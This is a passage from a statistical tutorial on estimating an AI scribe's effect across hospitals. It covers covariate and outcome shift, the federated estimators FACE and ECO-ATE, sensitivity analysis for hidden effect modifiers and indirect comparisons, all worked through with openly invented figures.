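Hospitals that buy the same software usually employ different staff, and similar clinicians at different hospitals often spend different amounts of time on notes. Correcting for a difference in staff (a covariate shift) is fairly routine, but a difference in outcomes among similar clinicians (an outcome shift) is much harder to handle. The methods for both come from medical statistics. The scribe figures are again invented.

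### Reweighting a source site's records

In section 1, hospital A adjusted for B's different staff by averaging B's savings for the two specialties, weighted by A's own mix. With ten characteristics, there could be more combinations of characteristics than clinicians, so B could not report a saving for each combination. B can instead reweight its records so that its staff resembles A's, then report a single saving.

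The weight on each record is the *density ratio*, the share of that kind of clinician at A divided by the share at B. Primary care makes up 80% of A's clinicians and 20% of B's, so a primary care clinician at B gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and a specialist gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. B's 360 primary care clinicians count as 1,440, and its 1,440 specialists count as 360. The weighted saving is 18 minutes, the correct figure for A.

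B has to find these weights without seeing A's records. Han, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Adaptive Causal Estimation (FACE) of Target Treatment Effects*, assume that the density ratio has the form

ω(x) = exp(γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the measured characteristics. Statisticians call this an *exponential tilt*. A sends the average of each characteristic, and B solves for the γ values at which its own weighted averages equal A's and the weights average one. In the example A sends only its 80%, and B finds γ₀ = −1.39 and γ₁ = 2.77, which give the weights 0.25 and 4.

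The weights balance only the averages that A sent. Suppose clinicians at both hospitals average 15 years of experience, with a standard deviation of 10 years at A and 5 at B, and the scribe saves each clinician 10 minutes plus 0.04 times the square of the difference between their experience and 15 years. Newcomers and veterans then save the most time, and the average saving is 14 minutes at A and 11 at B. Because average experience is the same at both hospitals, every weight is 1 and B still reports 11. If A had also sent its average of squared years, B would have given more weight to its newest and oldest clinicians and reported 14. Han and colleagues point out that such extra terms capture more differences but require sites to share more, and that balancing them may not be feasible when there are many characteristics.

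Averages can also hide a lack of overlap. If B employed no primary care clinicians, no set of weights could produce a share of 80%, so the failure would be obvious. But suppose B employs both primary care clinicians and residents, but no residents in primary care. B can still match A's share of each group, but its estimate for A's primary care residents then rests on primary care clinicians who aren't residents and residents who don't work in primary care.

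Reweighting also reduces precision. Records with unequal weights carry about as much information as (Σω)²/Σω² equally weighted records. For B's 1,800 clinicians, that comes to 554.

A therefore has reason to leave out characteristics that do not matter. *Improving efficiency in transporting average treatment effects* (2023) sets out which ones matter when the effect differs between populations only because the mix of effect modifiers differs. One of its estimators needs the target site to have recorded only the effect modifiers, and another needs only the modifiers whose distribution differs between the sites. For example, writing speed affects note time, but if it does not change the time saved, A need not send it. B still has to adjust for it when comparing its own users with its own non-users. Both estimators require somebody to know which characteristics are effect modifiers. A third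 does not, but it needs the target site to have recorded every covariate.

### Weighting source sites by agreement

Reweighting does nothing about outcome shift. FACE, the method of Han and colleagues, tries to deal with it by giving little weight to source sites whose results disagree with the target site's. It has three steps:

1. The target site fits a model of note time and a propensity model to its own records and computes the doubly robust estimate from section 2. It sends the source sites its covariate averages and the coefficients of its outcome model.
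2. Each source site applies the target site's outcome model to its own records and measures how far the predictions miss, weighting each record by the density ratio and by one over the probability of the treatment that person got. It sends the average miss to a coordinator.
3. The coordinator adds a weighted mixture of these corrections to the effect that the target site's model predicts.

Suppose A's model, fitted to few users, predicts a saving of 23 minutes for primary care clinicians and 10 for specialists. Primary care clinicians make up 80% of A's staff, so the average predicted saving is 20.4 minutes. In B's records, primary care clinicians save 3 minutes less than the model predicts, and specialists save what it predicts. Weighted by A's staff mix, the correction is 0.8 × (−3) = −2.4 minutes, which lowers the estimate to 18. Each site shares its summary statistics only once.

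The correction is valid if clinicians with the same measured characteristics have the same outcomes at A and B. Han and colleagues require this only of some source sites and do not need to know which. A penalized regression picks the weights. For a single source site, a simplified version of the idea is to choose the source's weight w to minimize

s_A²(1 − w)² + s_B²w² + λwδ²

where s_A and s_B are the two standard errors, δ is the gap between the two estimates of A's effect, and λ sets how severely to punish disagreement. The first two terms are the variance of the average. Take s_A = 5, s_B = 2.25 and λ = 1. If the two estimates agree perfectly, B gets 83% of the weight, as in inverse-variance weighting. With a gap of 6 minutes B gets 23%, and with a gap of more than about 7 it gets nothing.

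The rule takes A's own estimate as the standard, so it cannot help if that estimate is wrong. If A never recorded writing speed, confounding could inflate its estimated saving from 12 minutes to 18, as in section 1. If B did record it and correctly reports 12, the rule counts the 6-minute gap against B.

### When the target site recorded less

A source site with richer records can still contribute, even though the two sites cannot fit the same models. *Multiply Robust Federated Estimation of Targeted Average Treatment Effects* (2023) covers the case where the target site has only some of the source site's covariates. In the example, the source site's full set X is specialty and writing speed, and the target site's subset V is specialty alone.

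B predicts each clinician's note time, with and without the scribe, from both characteristics. It then averages those predictions within each specialty, and A applies the averages to its own staff. B also uses its records to compute two corrections, the average error of the detailed predictions and the average error from replacing them with specialty averages. B weights both by a density ratio that involves only specialty, because specialty is all that A can send.

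B's figures are therefore free of confounding by writing speed. To use them, an analyst must assume that clinicians in the same specialty have the same average outcomes at both hospitals. This assumption would fail if A's specialists included more fast writers than B's. A's estimate also adjusts only for specialty, so it is still confounded. A coordinator who judged B by its agreement with A would therefore make the mistake described above.

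*Multiply robust* means that the estimate can stay correct when several of the fitted models are wrong. This property does not protect the estimate if the assumption about the sites is wrong.

### How much disagreement a small site can detect

Agreement is easiest to study in the worked example from section 2. In that example, the source site's published coefficient was 6 minutes below the target site's, and the estimator of Hu and colleagues changed the estimated effect from 20 minutes (standard error 5) to 15.2 minutes (standard error 2.97).

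Suppose the source site's true coefficient is 6 minutes lower. The pooled estimate is then too low by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 minutes on average. Its standard error does not account for this bias, so a nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about 63% of the time. The only sign of the bias is the gap between the two estimated coefficients. That gap has a standard error of about 5 minutes, so a test at the 5% level would detect a difference only if the gap were at least 9.9 minutes, and it would miss the true difference almost four times in five.

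Pooling increases the average squared error once the true difference exceeds the standard error of the gap. If the true difference is h, pooling adds M²h² to the average squared error and removes M² times the variance of the gap, where M is the 0.8 in the example. These amounts are equal when h is 5 minutes, a difference the test would detect only 17% of the time.

More records at the source site would not solve this. Even if the source site's coefficient were known exactly, the target site would need almost 1,800 records, instead of 400, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6 minutes. With that many records, its target-only estimate would have a standard error of 2.4, so it would have much less need for the source site's data.

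Hu and colleagues address this with the adaptive version of their estimator mentioned in section 2. A rule that tests first and then pools can change the estimate abruptly. In the example, it moves the estimate by 7.8 minutes when the gap is 9.8 minutes, and not at all when the gap is 9.9. The adaptive estimate changes smoothly with the data. In large samples, it is as precise as if the analyst had known which statistics were transportable, which statisticians call an *oracle property*.

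The oracle property depends on the samples being large enough to tell good statistics from bad ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard when the populations are similar but not identical, and that confidence intervals from the large-sample formula may then be too narrow. They propose the *re-bootstrap* to bring the intervals' coverage back up when the difference between sites is about as large as the estimation error. It is a modified form of the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by drawing many new samples at random from the data and repeating the calculation on each. Wider intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they lose some of the precision that pooling was meant to provide.

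Cao and Yang (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability*, add a selection step. They first compute weights with a penalty on disagreement, and they prove that the weight of an incompatible site shrinks to zero as records accumulate. With ordinary sample sizes it can stay above zero, so they then drop every site whose weight falls below a threshold. They choose the threshold with the smallest estimated mean squared error:

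(τ̂ₑ − τ̂)² + 2·Cov(τ̂ₑ, τ̂) − Var(τ̂)

Here τ̂ is the target-only estimate and τ̂ₑ is the estimate with the remaining sites included. The bootstrap supplies the covariance and the variance.

In the worked example, the formula gives 4.8² + 2 × 8.8 − 25 = 15.6 with the source site and 25 without it, so the source site stays in. The formula would drop it at a gap of 7.1 minutes. This rule is stricter than the 5% test. It removes the source site about 42% of the time instead of 22% if the true difference is 6 minutes, and about 16% of the time instead of 5% if there is no true difference.

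*A New Targeted-Federated Learning Framework for Estimating Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (2025) likewise excludes source sites that do not appear transportable. It estimates how much an effect depends on a given characteristic, such as specialty, which takes more data than estimating an average effect.

### Modeling the outcome shift

In *Efficient collaborative learning of the average treatment effect under data sharing constraints*, Li and Duan (2024) criticize FACE because methods based on agreement can at best ignore a site with an outcome shift. They add that adaptive methods can perform poorly in small samples. Their method, ECO-ATE, estimates the outcome shift and corrects for it, so a site can contribute even when its outcomes differ.

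ECO-ATE applies an exponential tilt to outcomes:

p_B(y | a, x) = p_A(y | a, x) · exp(β·ξ(y, a, x)) / W(a, x)

The left side is the distribution of outcome y at B among people with treatment a and characteristics x, and p_A is the corresponding distribution at A. The analyst chooses the functions ξ, the data determine β, and W makes the probabilities add up to one.

In section 1's outcome shift, primary care clinicians at A average 100 minutes a day on notes without the AI scribe and 80 with it, and those at B average 70 without it. If the minutes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 at both hospitals, the tilt with ξ = y moves the average by 20² × β for users and non-users alike. Setting β = −0.075 therefore lowers both averages by 30 minutes, and the scribe still saves 20 minutes at B. If B's users instead average 65 minutes, the shift among users is only 15 minutes,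 and the analyst has to add a second function, a × y, with its own coefficient of +0.0375. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the coefficients are differences in log odds between the sites.

The method runs as follows.

1. Each source site sends its number of records, a summary of its mix of characteristics and treatment, the form of ξ, and the average of ξ over its records.
2. The target site reweights its own records to have the source site's mix. It then searches for the β at which those records, tilted, have the same average ξ that the source site reported. This is called *moment matching*. In the example, A looks for the tilt that turns its own averages of 100 and 80 minutes into B's 70 and 65.
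3. The target site broadcasts its fitted models to every source site. They include its propensity and outcome models, and the density ratios and β values of all the sites.
4. Each source site puts its own records through these models and returns three summaries. One, H, is the average contribution of its records to the effect estimate, computed as if β were known. The other two, L and I, describe how much information its records carry about β.
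5. The target site computes the same summaries for itself and adds everything up.

The final sum is

τ̂ = N₀ + (1/(k + 1)) · Σ (Hₛ + Mₛ)

where k is the number of source sites and the sum runs over all k + 1 sites. N₀ is the average effect that the target site's outcome model predicts for its own people, and Hₛ corrects it using the prediction errors at site s. Mₛ, which the target site builds from the L and I summaries, allows for the error in the estimated β.

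A source site sends data twice and receives data once, which Li and Duan count as two rounds of communication. This is not much, but the source sites have to take part. FACE also requires this, whereas Hu and colleagues' estimator can use a number published years ago.

The broadcast goes to every hospital because all their outcome distributions are tilted versions of A's, so a third hospital's records help estimate A's distribution and, through it, B's shift. The broadcast also gives every hospital a fitted description of how the others' outcomes differ.

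### How many parameters the shift needs

The benefit of a source site depends on how freely its outcomes may differ. Suppose A has 160 primary care clinicians, half of them with the scribe, and 40 specialists, of whom only two have it. B has its usual 1,800 clinicians, and half of each specialty use the scribe. The standard deviation among similar clinicians is 20 minutes. Treating the shift simply as a change in average minutes gives these standard errors for A's average saving:

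| Assumption about B's outcome shift | Parameters | Standard error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None, because A uses only its own records | 0 | 3.8 |
| A separate shift for users and non-users in each specialty | 4 | 3.8 |
| One shift for users and one for non-users | 2 | 2.9 |
| The same shift for everybody | 1 | 1.4 |

With four parameters, each of B's four group averages has its own unknown shift, so none of them helps estimate A's averages. With two parameters, B's data still show how specialists who use the scribe compare with primary care clinicians who use it, which A can hardly measure because it has only two specialist users. With one parameter, B's saving is the same as A's, and A gets the full benefit of B's size.

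A wrong choice can cause a large error. If the analyst assumes one shift for everybody, but B's primary care clinicians save 5 minutes and A's save 20, the combined estimate for A's primary care clinicians is 9.6 minutes.

### What the guarantee requires

Li and Duan prove that ECO-ATE cannot suffer negative transfer in large samples. Adding a source site introduces no bias and does not make the estimate less precise than the target-only estimate, however much the two sites' outcomes differ. This guarantee is stronger than any possible with agreement-based methods, but it holds only under several conditions.

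The most demanding assumption is that the analyst has chosen the correct form for the shift. Li and Duan write that each source site "will have to make an educated guess" based on historical data and knowledge of the field. If a site is unsure, they recommend including more functions than it probably needs. Unnecessary functions reduce the gain in precision, but in theory never below zero. This advice is sound for avoiding harm, but the table above shows that a shift flexible enough to be safe in every case may make the source site useless.

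The sites must also overlap in outcomes as well as in characteristics and treatments. If B's record software stops counting at 120 minutes and some clinicians at A spend 150, tilting A's distribution cannot produce B's, because tilting cannot reduce the probability of a possible outcome to zero.

Finally, the fitted models have to be accurate, because the estimate's error includes products of two models' errors, such as the outcome model's and the density ratio model's. Each product has to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of records. With 10,000 records that benchmark is 0.01, so two models that are each off by somewhat less than 0.1 are accurate enough. Li and Duan expect this to be feasible with a few covariates and difficult with many.

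### Sites of unequal size

The final sum gives every site the same weight, 1/(k + 1). The theory behind the guarantee instead concerns an average over all the records, in which a site with nₛ of the n records has weight nₛ/n. The two weightings are identical only if every site has the same number of records, as in Li and Duan's simulations, where each had 2,000.

Equal weights do not bias the estimate if the models are correct, but they can make it less precise. Suppose a target site with 400 records adds an otherwise identical source site with 50. Weighting the sites by their number of records makes the standard error about 6% smaller than using the target alone. Weighting them equally makes it 50% larger than using the target alone, because half of the correction then comes from 50 people. This negative transfer comes only from the weights, so sites of different sizes should be weighted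 by nₛ/n.

### Assuming only a stable effect

FACE assumes that similar people have the same outcomes at both sites, with the treatment and without it. It is often more plausible that only the treatment's effect is the same. Cao and Yang derive estimators under this weaker assumption for any number of sites and several measures of effect. Their main example is the *risk ratio*, the rate of an outcome with the treatment divided by the rate without it.

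Suppose an AI alert lowers deaths from 4.0% to 3.6% at hospital A and from 2.0% to 1.8% at hospital B, where patients are healthier in ways that nobody recorded. The reductions differ, at 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, but the risk ratio is 0.9 at both hospitals. An analyst who assumes only that the ratio is the same at both hospitals can use data from both to estimate it, then multiply it by A's own baseline of 4.0% to get A's death rate with the alert, 3.6%.

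With 2,000 patients in each group, A alone would have a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.66 to 1.23. Adding B, with 20,000 in each group, narrows it to about 0.79 to 1.02. An analyst who instead assumed that the difference was the same at both sites would apply B's reduction of 0.2 percentage points to A, which is half of A's true reduction.

The estimator rescales the source site's prediction errors by the ratio of the two baselines. A's baseline is twice B's, so an unexpected death among B's users counts double. Cao and Yang show that, other things being equal, a site gets more weight if its outcomes vary less, if it has more people like the target site's, or if its baseline is higher, because the scaling ratio is easier to measure when the outcome is common.

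Cao and Yang prove that when outcomes are the same at all sites, an estimator that uses this fact can have a smaller variance than one that relies only on a stable effect. They base site selection on the weaker assumption of a stable effect, so that sites with different baselines can still contribute. Their estimator is also multiply robust, meaning it stays correct if the effect model is right and each site has at least one of its propensity and baseline models right, or if only the effect model is wrong.

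The analyst still has to decide which measure is stable across sites. If the treatment has an effect and two sites have different baselines, the difference and the ratio cannot both be equal across the sites. An AI scribe that drafts a fixed share of every note would cut note time by a stable percentage, while one that removes a single daily chore would save a stable number of minutes. The hospital with human scribes fits neither pattern. Its primary care clinicians go from 70 minutes to 65. Applied to A, that result gives a saving of 5 minutes if the difference is stable and 7 if the ratio is, but the true saving at A is 20.

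## Theory: differences that summary statistics cannot reveal

The estimators that allow for differences between sites work when somebody has recorded how two hospitals differ or correctly guessed the form of the difference. But two hospitals can send identical summary statistics even though the scribe saves very different amounts of time at each. The scribe examples below are again invented, and the theory comes from drug trials and other health studies.

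### An effect modifier that nobody recorded

Suppose the AI scribe saves 30 minutes a day for clinicians who write long notes and no time for anyone else. Long-note writers make up 60% of the staff at hospital A and 20% at hospital B, so the deployment effect is 18 minutes at A and 6 at B. Neither hospital recorded who writes long notes. If the two hospitals have the same mix of specialties, ages and job types, every density ratio is 1, and B's reweighted estimate for A is still 6 minutes. More records from B would narrow the confidence interval around 6 but would not bring the estimate closer to 18.

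Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026) derive a formula for this error in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*. If the effect varies linearly with the hidden characteristic, the error is the change in effect per unit of that characteristic multiplied by the difference in its mean between the two populations. Here it is 30 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 12 minutes. Only the difference that remains after adjustment counts. If specialty partly predicted note length, and reweighting by specialty raised B's share of long-note writers from 20% to 45%, the error would shrink to 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 minutes.

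The best response is to record the modifier. Hospitals can often get note length from their record software, and the scribe study in section 1 already adjusted for each clinician's earlier habits. It would be much harder to record whether a clinician edits the scribe's drafts or rewrites them completely.

*Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) covers the case where only the source site has recorded the modifier. B's records then show that the scribe saves 30 minutes for long-note writers and nothing for the rest, and A has to guess only its share of long-note writers. If A's managers are sure that the share is between 40% and 70%, A's average saving is between 12 and 21 minutes.

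Estimates from several source sites can also be compared with one another. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies*, adjust each site's estimate to the target population separately and test whether the results differ. If B has 20% long-note writers and a third hospital has 50%, their estimates for A are 6 and 15 minutes. With a standard error of 2.5 minutes for each estimate, the 9-minute gap is about 2.5 times its own standard error, so the test would probably detect a problem. But if three source hospitals all have 20%, all three estimates are about 6 minutes, and the test detects no difference even though each is 12 minutes too low. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish correct estimates from estimates that share the same error, so agreement between sites is weak evidence that the estimates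 are right.

### How strong a hidden modifier would have to be

If nobody can measure the modifier, the analyst can still use a *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. The simplest version multiplies an assumed maximum strength by an assumed maximum imbalance. With limits of 30 minutes and 40 percentage points, A's saving is within 12 minutes of B's estimate of 6, so between −6 and 18 minutes.

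An interval like this is only as reliable as the limits used to compute it. When Asiaee and colleagues simulated a hidden modifier, the interval (before any allowance for sampling error) never contained the true effect if the assumed strength was below the true value, and always contained it otherwise.

It is hard to set limits in minutes for a characteristic that nobody can name. Asiaee and colleagues therefore restate the problem in shares of variation. For a hidden modifier to cause an error of at least b minutes, it must satisfy

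R²(effect) × R²(site) ≥ Var(S) · (1 − R²(S, X)) · (b/σ)²

Adjusting for the measured characteristics X leaves some variation in individual savings and in site membership. The first term on the left is the share of the remaining variation in savings that the modifier explains, and the second is the share of the remaining variation in site membership that it explains. S is which of the two sites a clinician belongs to, R²(S, X) is how well X predicts S, and σ is the standard deviation of individual savings among similar clinicians. Asiaee and colleagues call the right-hand side the *robustness value*.

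If A and B contribute equal numbers of clinicians with the same measured characteristics, Var(S) is 0.25 and R²(S, X) is zero. Overall, 40% of clinicians save 30 minutes and the rest save nothing, so σ is 14.7 minutes. An error of 6 minutes, enough to reduce B's estimated saving to zero, requires a product of 0.25 × (6/14.7)² = 0.042. A modifier that explained about a fifth of the variation in savings and a fifth of the variation in site membership would be strong enough. Note length explains all the variation in savings and 17% of the variation in site membership, so its product is 0.17, exactly the value required for an error of 12 minutes.

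A coordinator can calculate the robustness value without individual records. R²(S, X) comes from the cross-product matrices of section 2, because S is constant within each site. σ is harder to obtain, because nobody can observe individual savings. Asiaee and colleagues suggest replacing it with the square root of the summed outcome variances of users and non-users. Liu and colleagues point out that σ can exceed this figure only if people's outcomes with and without the treatment are negatively correlated, which is unlikely for note-writing time. The substitute is cautious. If the standard deviation is 20 minutes in each group, it sets σ at 28 minutes and lowers the robustness value from 0.042 to 0.011.

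To judge whether a value is large, the analyst can calculate the product for a recorded characteristic as if it were missing. In an example from Asiaee and colleagues, reversing the sign of an effect requires a product of 0.04, and age, the strongest recorded modifier, has a product of 0.02. A hidden modifier would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the sign. This is reassuring only if the recorded characteristics are the important ones. Hospitals record clinicians' specialty and years since training for personnel purposes, and these may not predict well who benefits from a scribe.

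*Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (2022) describes another sensitivity analysis, which leaves out the modifier. The analyst instead states directly how much outcomes could differ between similar people inside and outside the trial. Asiaee and colleagues object that the parameters in such methods lack a direct interpretation. This objection seems weak for a scribe, because managers can discuss whether similar clinicians at A might save 8 minutes more than those at B.

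Liu and colleagues' version covers several studies, including studies without randomization, but it requires that the hidden modifier is not also a confounder. Confounding within a source site needs a separate check. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes one that needs only an estimate and its confidence interval, so a coordinator can run it even if a site shares nothing else.

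### The same averages, different combinations

Now suppose both hospitals recorded everything that matters. Half the clinicians at each are women, and half work in primary care. The scribe saves women in primary care 40 minutes a day and saves everyone else nothing. At A, all the women work in primary care, so the deployment effect is 20 minutes. At B, all the women are specialists, so the effect is zero. Both hospitals report the same two averages, so reweighting one to match the other's averages changes nothing.

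One more statistic reveals the difference. The share of clinicians who are women in primary care is 50% at A and 0% at B, and a coordinator can read it off each hospital's cross-product matrix. In this extreme case, the coordinator learns only that B cannot help, because B has no women in primary care. If B instead had all four combinations of gender and field in equal numbers, its own effect would be 10 minutes. After receiving A's 50% share, B could give double weight to women in primary care and men in specialties and no weight to the others, and would then report the correct effect of 20 minutes.

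Covariances describe only pairs of characteristics, so they can miss an effect that depends on three. Suppose a third characteristic, part-time work, also applies to half of each hospital's staff. At one hospital, a quarter of the clinicians have all three characteristics and the rest have exactly one. At another, a quarter have none and the rest have exactly two. In both cases, the rest are split equally among the three possibilities. Every average is then one half and every pair of characteristics occurs in a quarter of the staff, so the two hospitals' cross-product matrices are proportional. But if the scribe saves 40 minutes only for clinicians with all three characteristics, the average effect is 10 minutes at the first hospital and zero at the second. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, covariances describe 45 pairs, while there are 1,024 possible combinations.

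Tables of effects by subgroup provide a different kind of information. Trial reports usually give them for one characteristic at a time, such as men against women and then older against younger patients. Shi, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-interpretable meta-analysis using aggregate data*, combine such tables as follows:

1. The analyst writes the effect as a formula in the characteristics, with unknown coefficients.
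2. For each trial, the analyst reweights a reference set of records until it matches the trial's published averages.
3. The analyst uses the reweighted records to work out what effect the formula implies for each subgroup, and chooses the coefficients that come closest to the published effects.
4. The analyst averages the formula over the target population.

The result depends on choosing a suitable formula. If B has equal numbers of all four combinations, its table shows savings of 20 minutes for women, 0 for men, 20 for primary care and 0 for specialists. The formula −10 + 20 × (woman) + 20 × (primary care) reproduces all four numbers exactly. But it predicts 10 minutes for any hospital that is half women and half primary care, including A, where the true figure is 20.

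The correct formula needs a term for women in primary care, so it has four coefficients. B's table contains only three independent numbers, because the effects for men and women have the same average as the effects for the two specialties. A table entry for women in primary care could supply the missing number, as could a second source site with a different mix of combinations of sex and specialty. Shi and colleagues state the general rule that the published effects must include at least as many independent numbers as there are coefficients.

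Shi and colleagues' simulations used a straight-line formula that was only approximately right. With five trials, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 93.5% to 95.9% of the time, while a conventional meta-analysis was far off because it estimated the effect for a different population. They also applied the method to four trials of SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that also treat heart failure. For a population of 383,896 British patients, they estimated 34 fewer cardiovascular deaths or heart-failure hospitalizations per 1,000 patients. They had only summary statistics for those patients, so they generated artificial patients from a model of how three characteristics occur together, which made the combinations in the target population partly an assumption.

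If at least one site analyses its own individual records, *multilevel network meta-regression* can add the other sites' summaries. *Multilevel network meta‐regression for population‐adjusted treatment comparisons* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. The analyst fits one individual-level regression directly to the records. For a site with only summaries, the analyst averages the regression's predictions over that site's mix of people and compares the average with the published result. This avoids *aggregation bias*, the error that comes from treating a relationship between site averages as if it held for individuals. Sites A and B have identical averages, so a regression across sites cannot explain why A saves 20 minutes and B none, but an individual-level regression with a term for women in primary care can, if the analyst knows how common they are at each site.

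The method was built for networks of trials that compare several treatments, so it could suit a group of hospitals that use different scribes. *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* applies it to six treatments for the skin disease psoriasis, using records from three trials and summaries from a fourth. *Multilevel network meta-regression for multistate models* (2026) extends it to diseases in which patients can get worse before they die.

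### A site that gave the tool to everyone

Suppose B switched on the scribe for the whole hospital at once, which is easy to do with software. Its clinicians now average 60 minutes a day on notes, while clinicians at A without the scribe average 90. The 30-minute gap combines the scribe's saving with any other difference between the hospitals. The scribe saves 15 minutes if B's clinicians would have averaged 75 without it, and 30 if they would have averaged 90. B's records since the switch fit both possibilities equally well, even if the two hospitals' staff are identical on every measured characteristic.

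Medical statisticians call a comparison *anchored* if every study has a group on the same comparison treatment, and *unanchored* otherwise. Anchoring removes many differences between studies because each study subtracts its own baseline. According to *Assessing the Impact of Covariate Distribution and Positivity Violation* (2025), a study with only one arm cannot be used in an anchored comparison, and such studies are increasingly common. An analyst who uses B's clinicians anyway must assume that similar clinicians with the scribe would spend the same time on notes at either hospital.

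B's records from before the switch are a better comparison group, but the effects of any other change that month, such as an update to the record software, would be counted as part of the scribe's effect. A hospital that has not yet switched can get a better comparison by introducing the scribe one department at a time, preferably in random order, so that it has both users and non-users for some months.

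Overlap can also fail for only one kind of clinician. Liu and colleagues require each kind of person in the target population to appear in at least one study, so a study of adolescents and a study of adults can together cover a population that includes both. Similarly, a hospital without residents and a clinic that tested the scribe only on residents could together cover A. But neither part of the estimate could then be checked against another site.

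### An outcome shift with no limits

For clinicians of a given type, let δ₁ be the amount by which B's average note time with the scribe exceeds A's, and δ₀ the same difference without the scribe. Then

saving at A = saving at B + δ₁ − δ₀

In the outcome shift from section 1, δ₁ is −15 and δ₀ is −30, so the formula converts B's saving of 5 minutes into A's saving of 20 minutes.

If δ₁ and δ₀ can take any value, every possible saving at A is consistent with B's records. An analyst then can learn nothing about A's effect from B's outcomes, as with the four-parameter shift in section 3. Li and Duan attribute such shifts to effect modifiers that some sites did not measure and to modifiers with little overlap between sites, so the earlier examples in this section lead to the same problem.

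Any gain in precision therefore requires restricting the shift, as ECO-ATE does with its few parameters and Cao and Yang do by assuming a stable effect. A weaker restriction limits the difference between δ₁ and δ₀ to at most D. Suppose A's own estimate has a standard error of 5 minutes, for a 95% confidence interval of ±9.8 minutes, and B's has a standard error of 1 minute.

| Largest difference in savings allowed (D, minutes) | Interval for A's saving based on B's records |
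|---|---|
| 0 | ±2.0 |
| 2 | ±4.0 |
| 5 | ±7.0 |
| 10 | ±12.0 |

B's interval is narrower than A's own only if D is below 7.8 minutes. More records at B would shrink the 2.0 but not D. The true difference in section 1's example is 15 minutes, so an analyst who knew about B's human scribes and set D high enough to cover that difference would get a wider interval from B than from A alone. Analysts have to base D on knowledge of how the two hospitals work, or on evidence about how much effects generally vary between sites.

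### An answer for the other population

A hospital may have to choose between two AI scribes, P and Q, that nobody has compared directly. Each vendor has run a trial of its own product against ordinary typing, and has the records from that trial but only the published averages from the other vendor's.

| | Scribe P | Scribe Q |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes saved, primary care | 24 | 9 |
| Minutes saved, specialists | 6 | 21 |
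| Share of primary care in the vendor's own trial | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average minutes saved in that trial | 12 | 13 |

The usual method in such cases is *matching-adjusted indirect comparison*. The analyst reweights one trial's records until their averages match those published for the other trial, recalculates the effect, and subtracts the other trial's published effect. When P's vendor reweights its clinicians to two-thirds primary care, P's saving rises to 18 minutes, 5 more than Q's published 13. When Q's vendor reweights its clinicians to one-third primary care, Q's saving rises to 17 minutes, 5 more than P's published 12.

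Each vendor has correctly estimated the difference for the population of the other vendor's trial. Fang and He (2025), in *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons*, credit Jiang and colleagues (2025) with pointing out this paradox in comparisons of drugs. In Fang and He's simulation of two trials with 600 people each, the two analyses favored opposite treatments in 64.8% of repetitions. They chose characteristics that modified the two treatments' effects in opposite directions, so the figure does not show how often real comparisons conflict.

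Fang and He propose that a neutral arbitrator, such as the agency assessing the drugs, have both companies estimate effects for the same population. They choose the *overlap population*, which gives most weight to the kinds of people common in both trials. Each company sends the arbitrator its participants' characteristics but not their outcomes. The arbitrator estimates the probability that a person with given characteristics belongs to the first trial, and weights each person by the probability of belonging to the other trial. If the two scribe trials are equally large, the weights make each trial half primary care and half specialists. Both scribes then save 15 minutes.

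The overlap weights also keep more of the data. In the simulation, matching reduced each trial's effective sample size from 600 people to about 50 or 62, while overlap weights reduced it to about 272. If the companies will not share any individual records, each can simulate the other's participants from published averages, using a procedure the arbitrator has fixed. If the other company has not published covariances, Fang and He suggest using those from one's own trial, which assumes that characteristics are related in the same way in both trials.

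However, the overlap population may not resemble the clinicians at the hospital buying the scribe. If 80% of them work in primary care, P would save an average of 20.4 minutes per clinician and Q 11.4, so a finding of no difference would be a poor guide. The hospital should first specify its own population, then ask for both effects in that population. Shi and colleagues extend their method to do this, with a separate effect formula for each treatment. The hospital could also calculate both effects itself from the savings by specialty in the table.

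*Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (Chandler and Ishak, 2026) describes how analysts often instead carry an effect over to the other trial's population and then apply the result to the population they care about, rarely stating what the second step assumes. The usual justification is the *shared effect modifier assumption*, under which the same characteristics change both treatments' effects by the same amount. The assumption is false here because working in primary care adds 18 minutes to P's saving and takes 12 minutes off Q's. If primary care work added 18 minutes to both, the difference between P and Q would be the same at every hospital.

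According to *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024), multilevel network meta-regression can also produce estimates for any target population, but it needs an extra assumption, such as shared effect modifiers.

For some measures of effect, even shared modifiers are not enough. Chandler and Ishak show that the overall odds ratio generally depends on the mix of patients. Suppose an AI alert halves the odds of death for every patient. Low-risk patients' death rate falls from 5% to 2.6%, and high-risk patients' from 50% to 33.3%. In a hospital with equal numbers of each, the overall rate falls from 27.5% to 17.9%. The overall odds ratio is then 0.58, although it is 0.5 for each patient. Fang and He recommend comparing risk ratios or differences in rates instead. The differences here are 2.4 and 16.7 percentage points, and any hospital that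 knows its share of high-risk patients can average them correctly.

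## Simulations and pooled datasets split into sites

Hospitals that cannot share records cannot check a federated estimate against the one they would get from their combined records. Researchers therefore test these methods on records that are already in one place. They divide the records into sites, share only summary statistics between the sites, and compare the result with the estimate from the undivided data.

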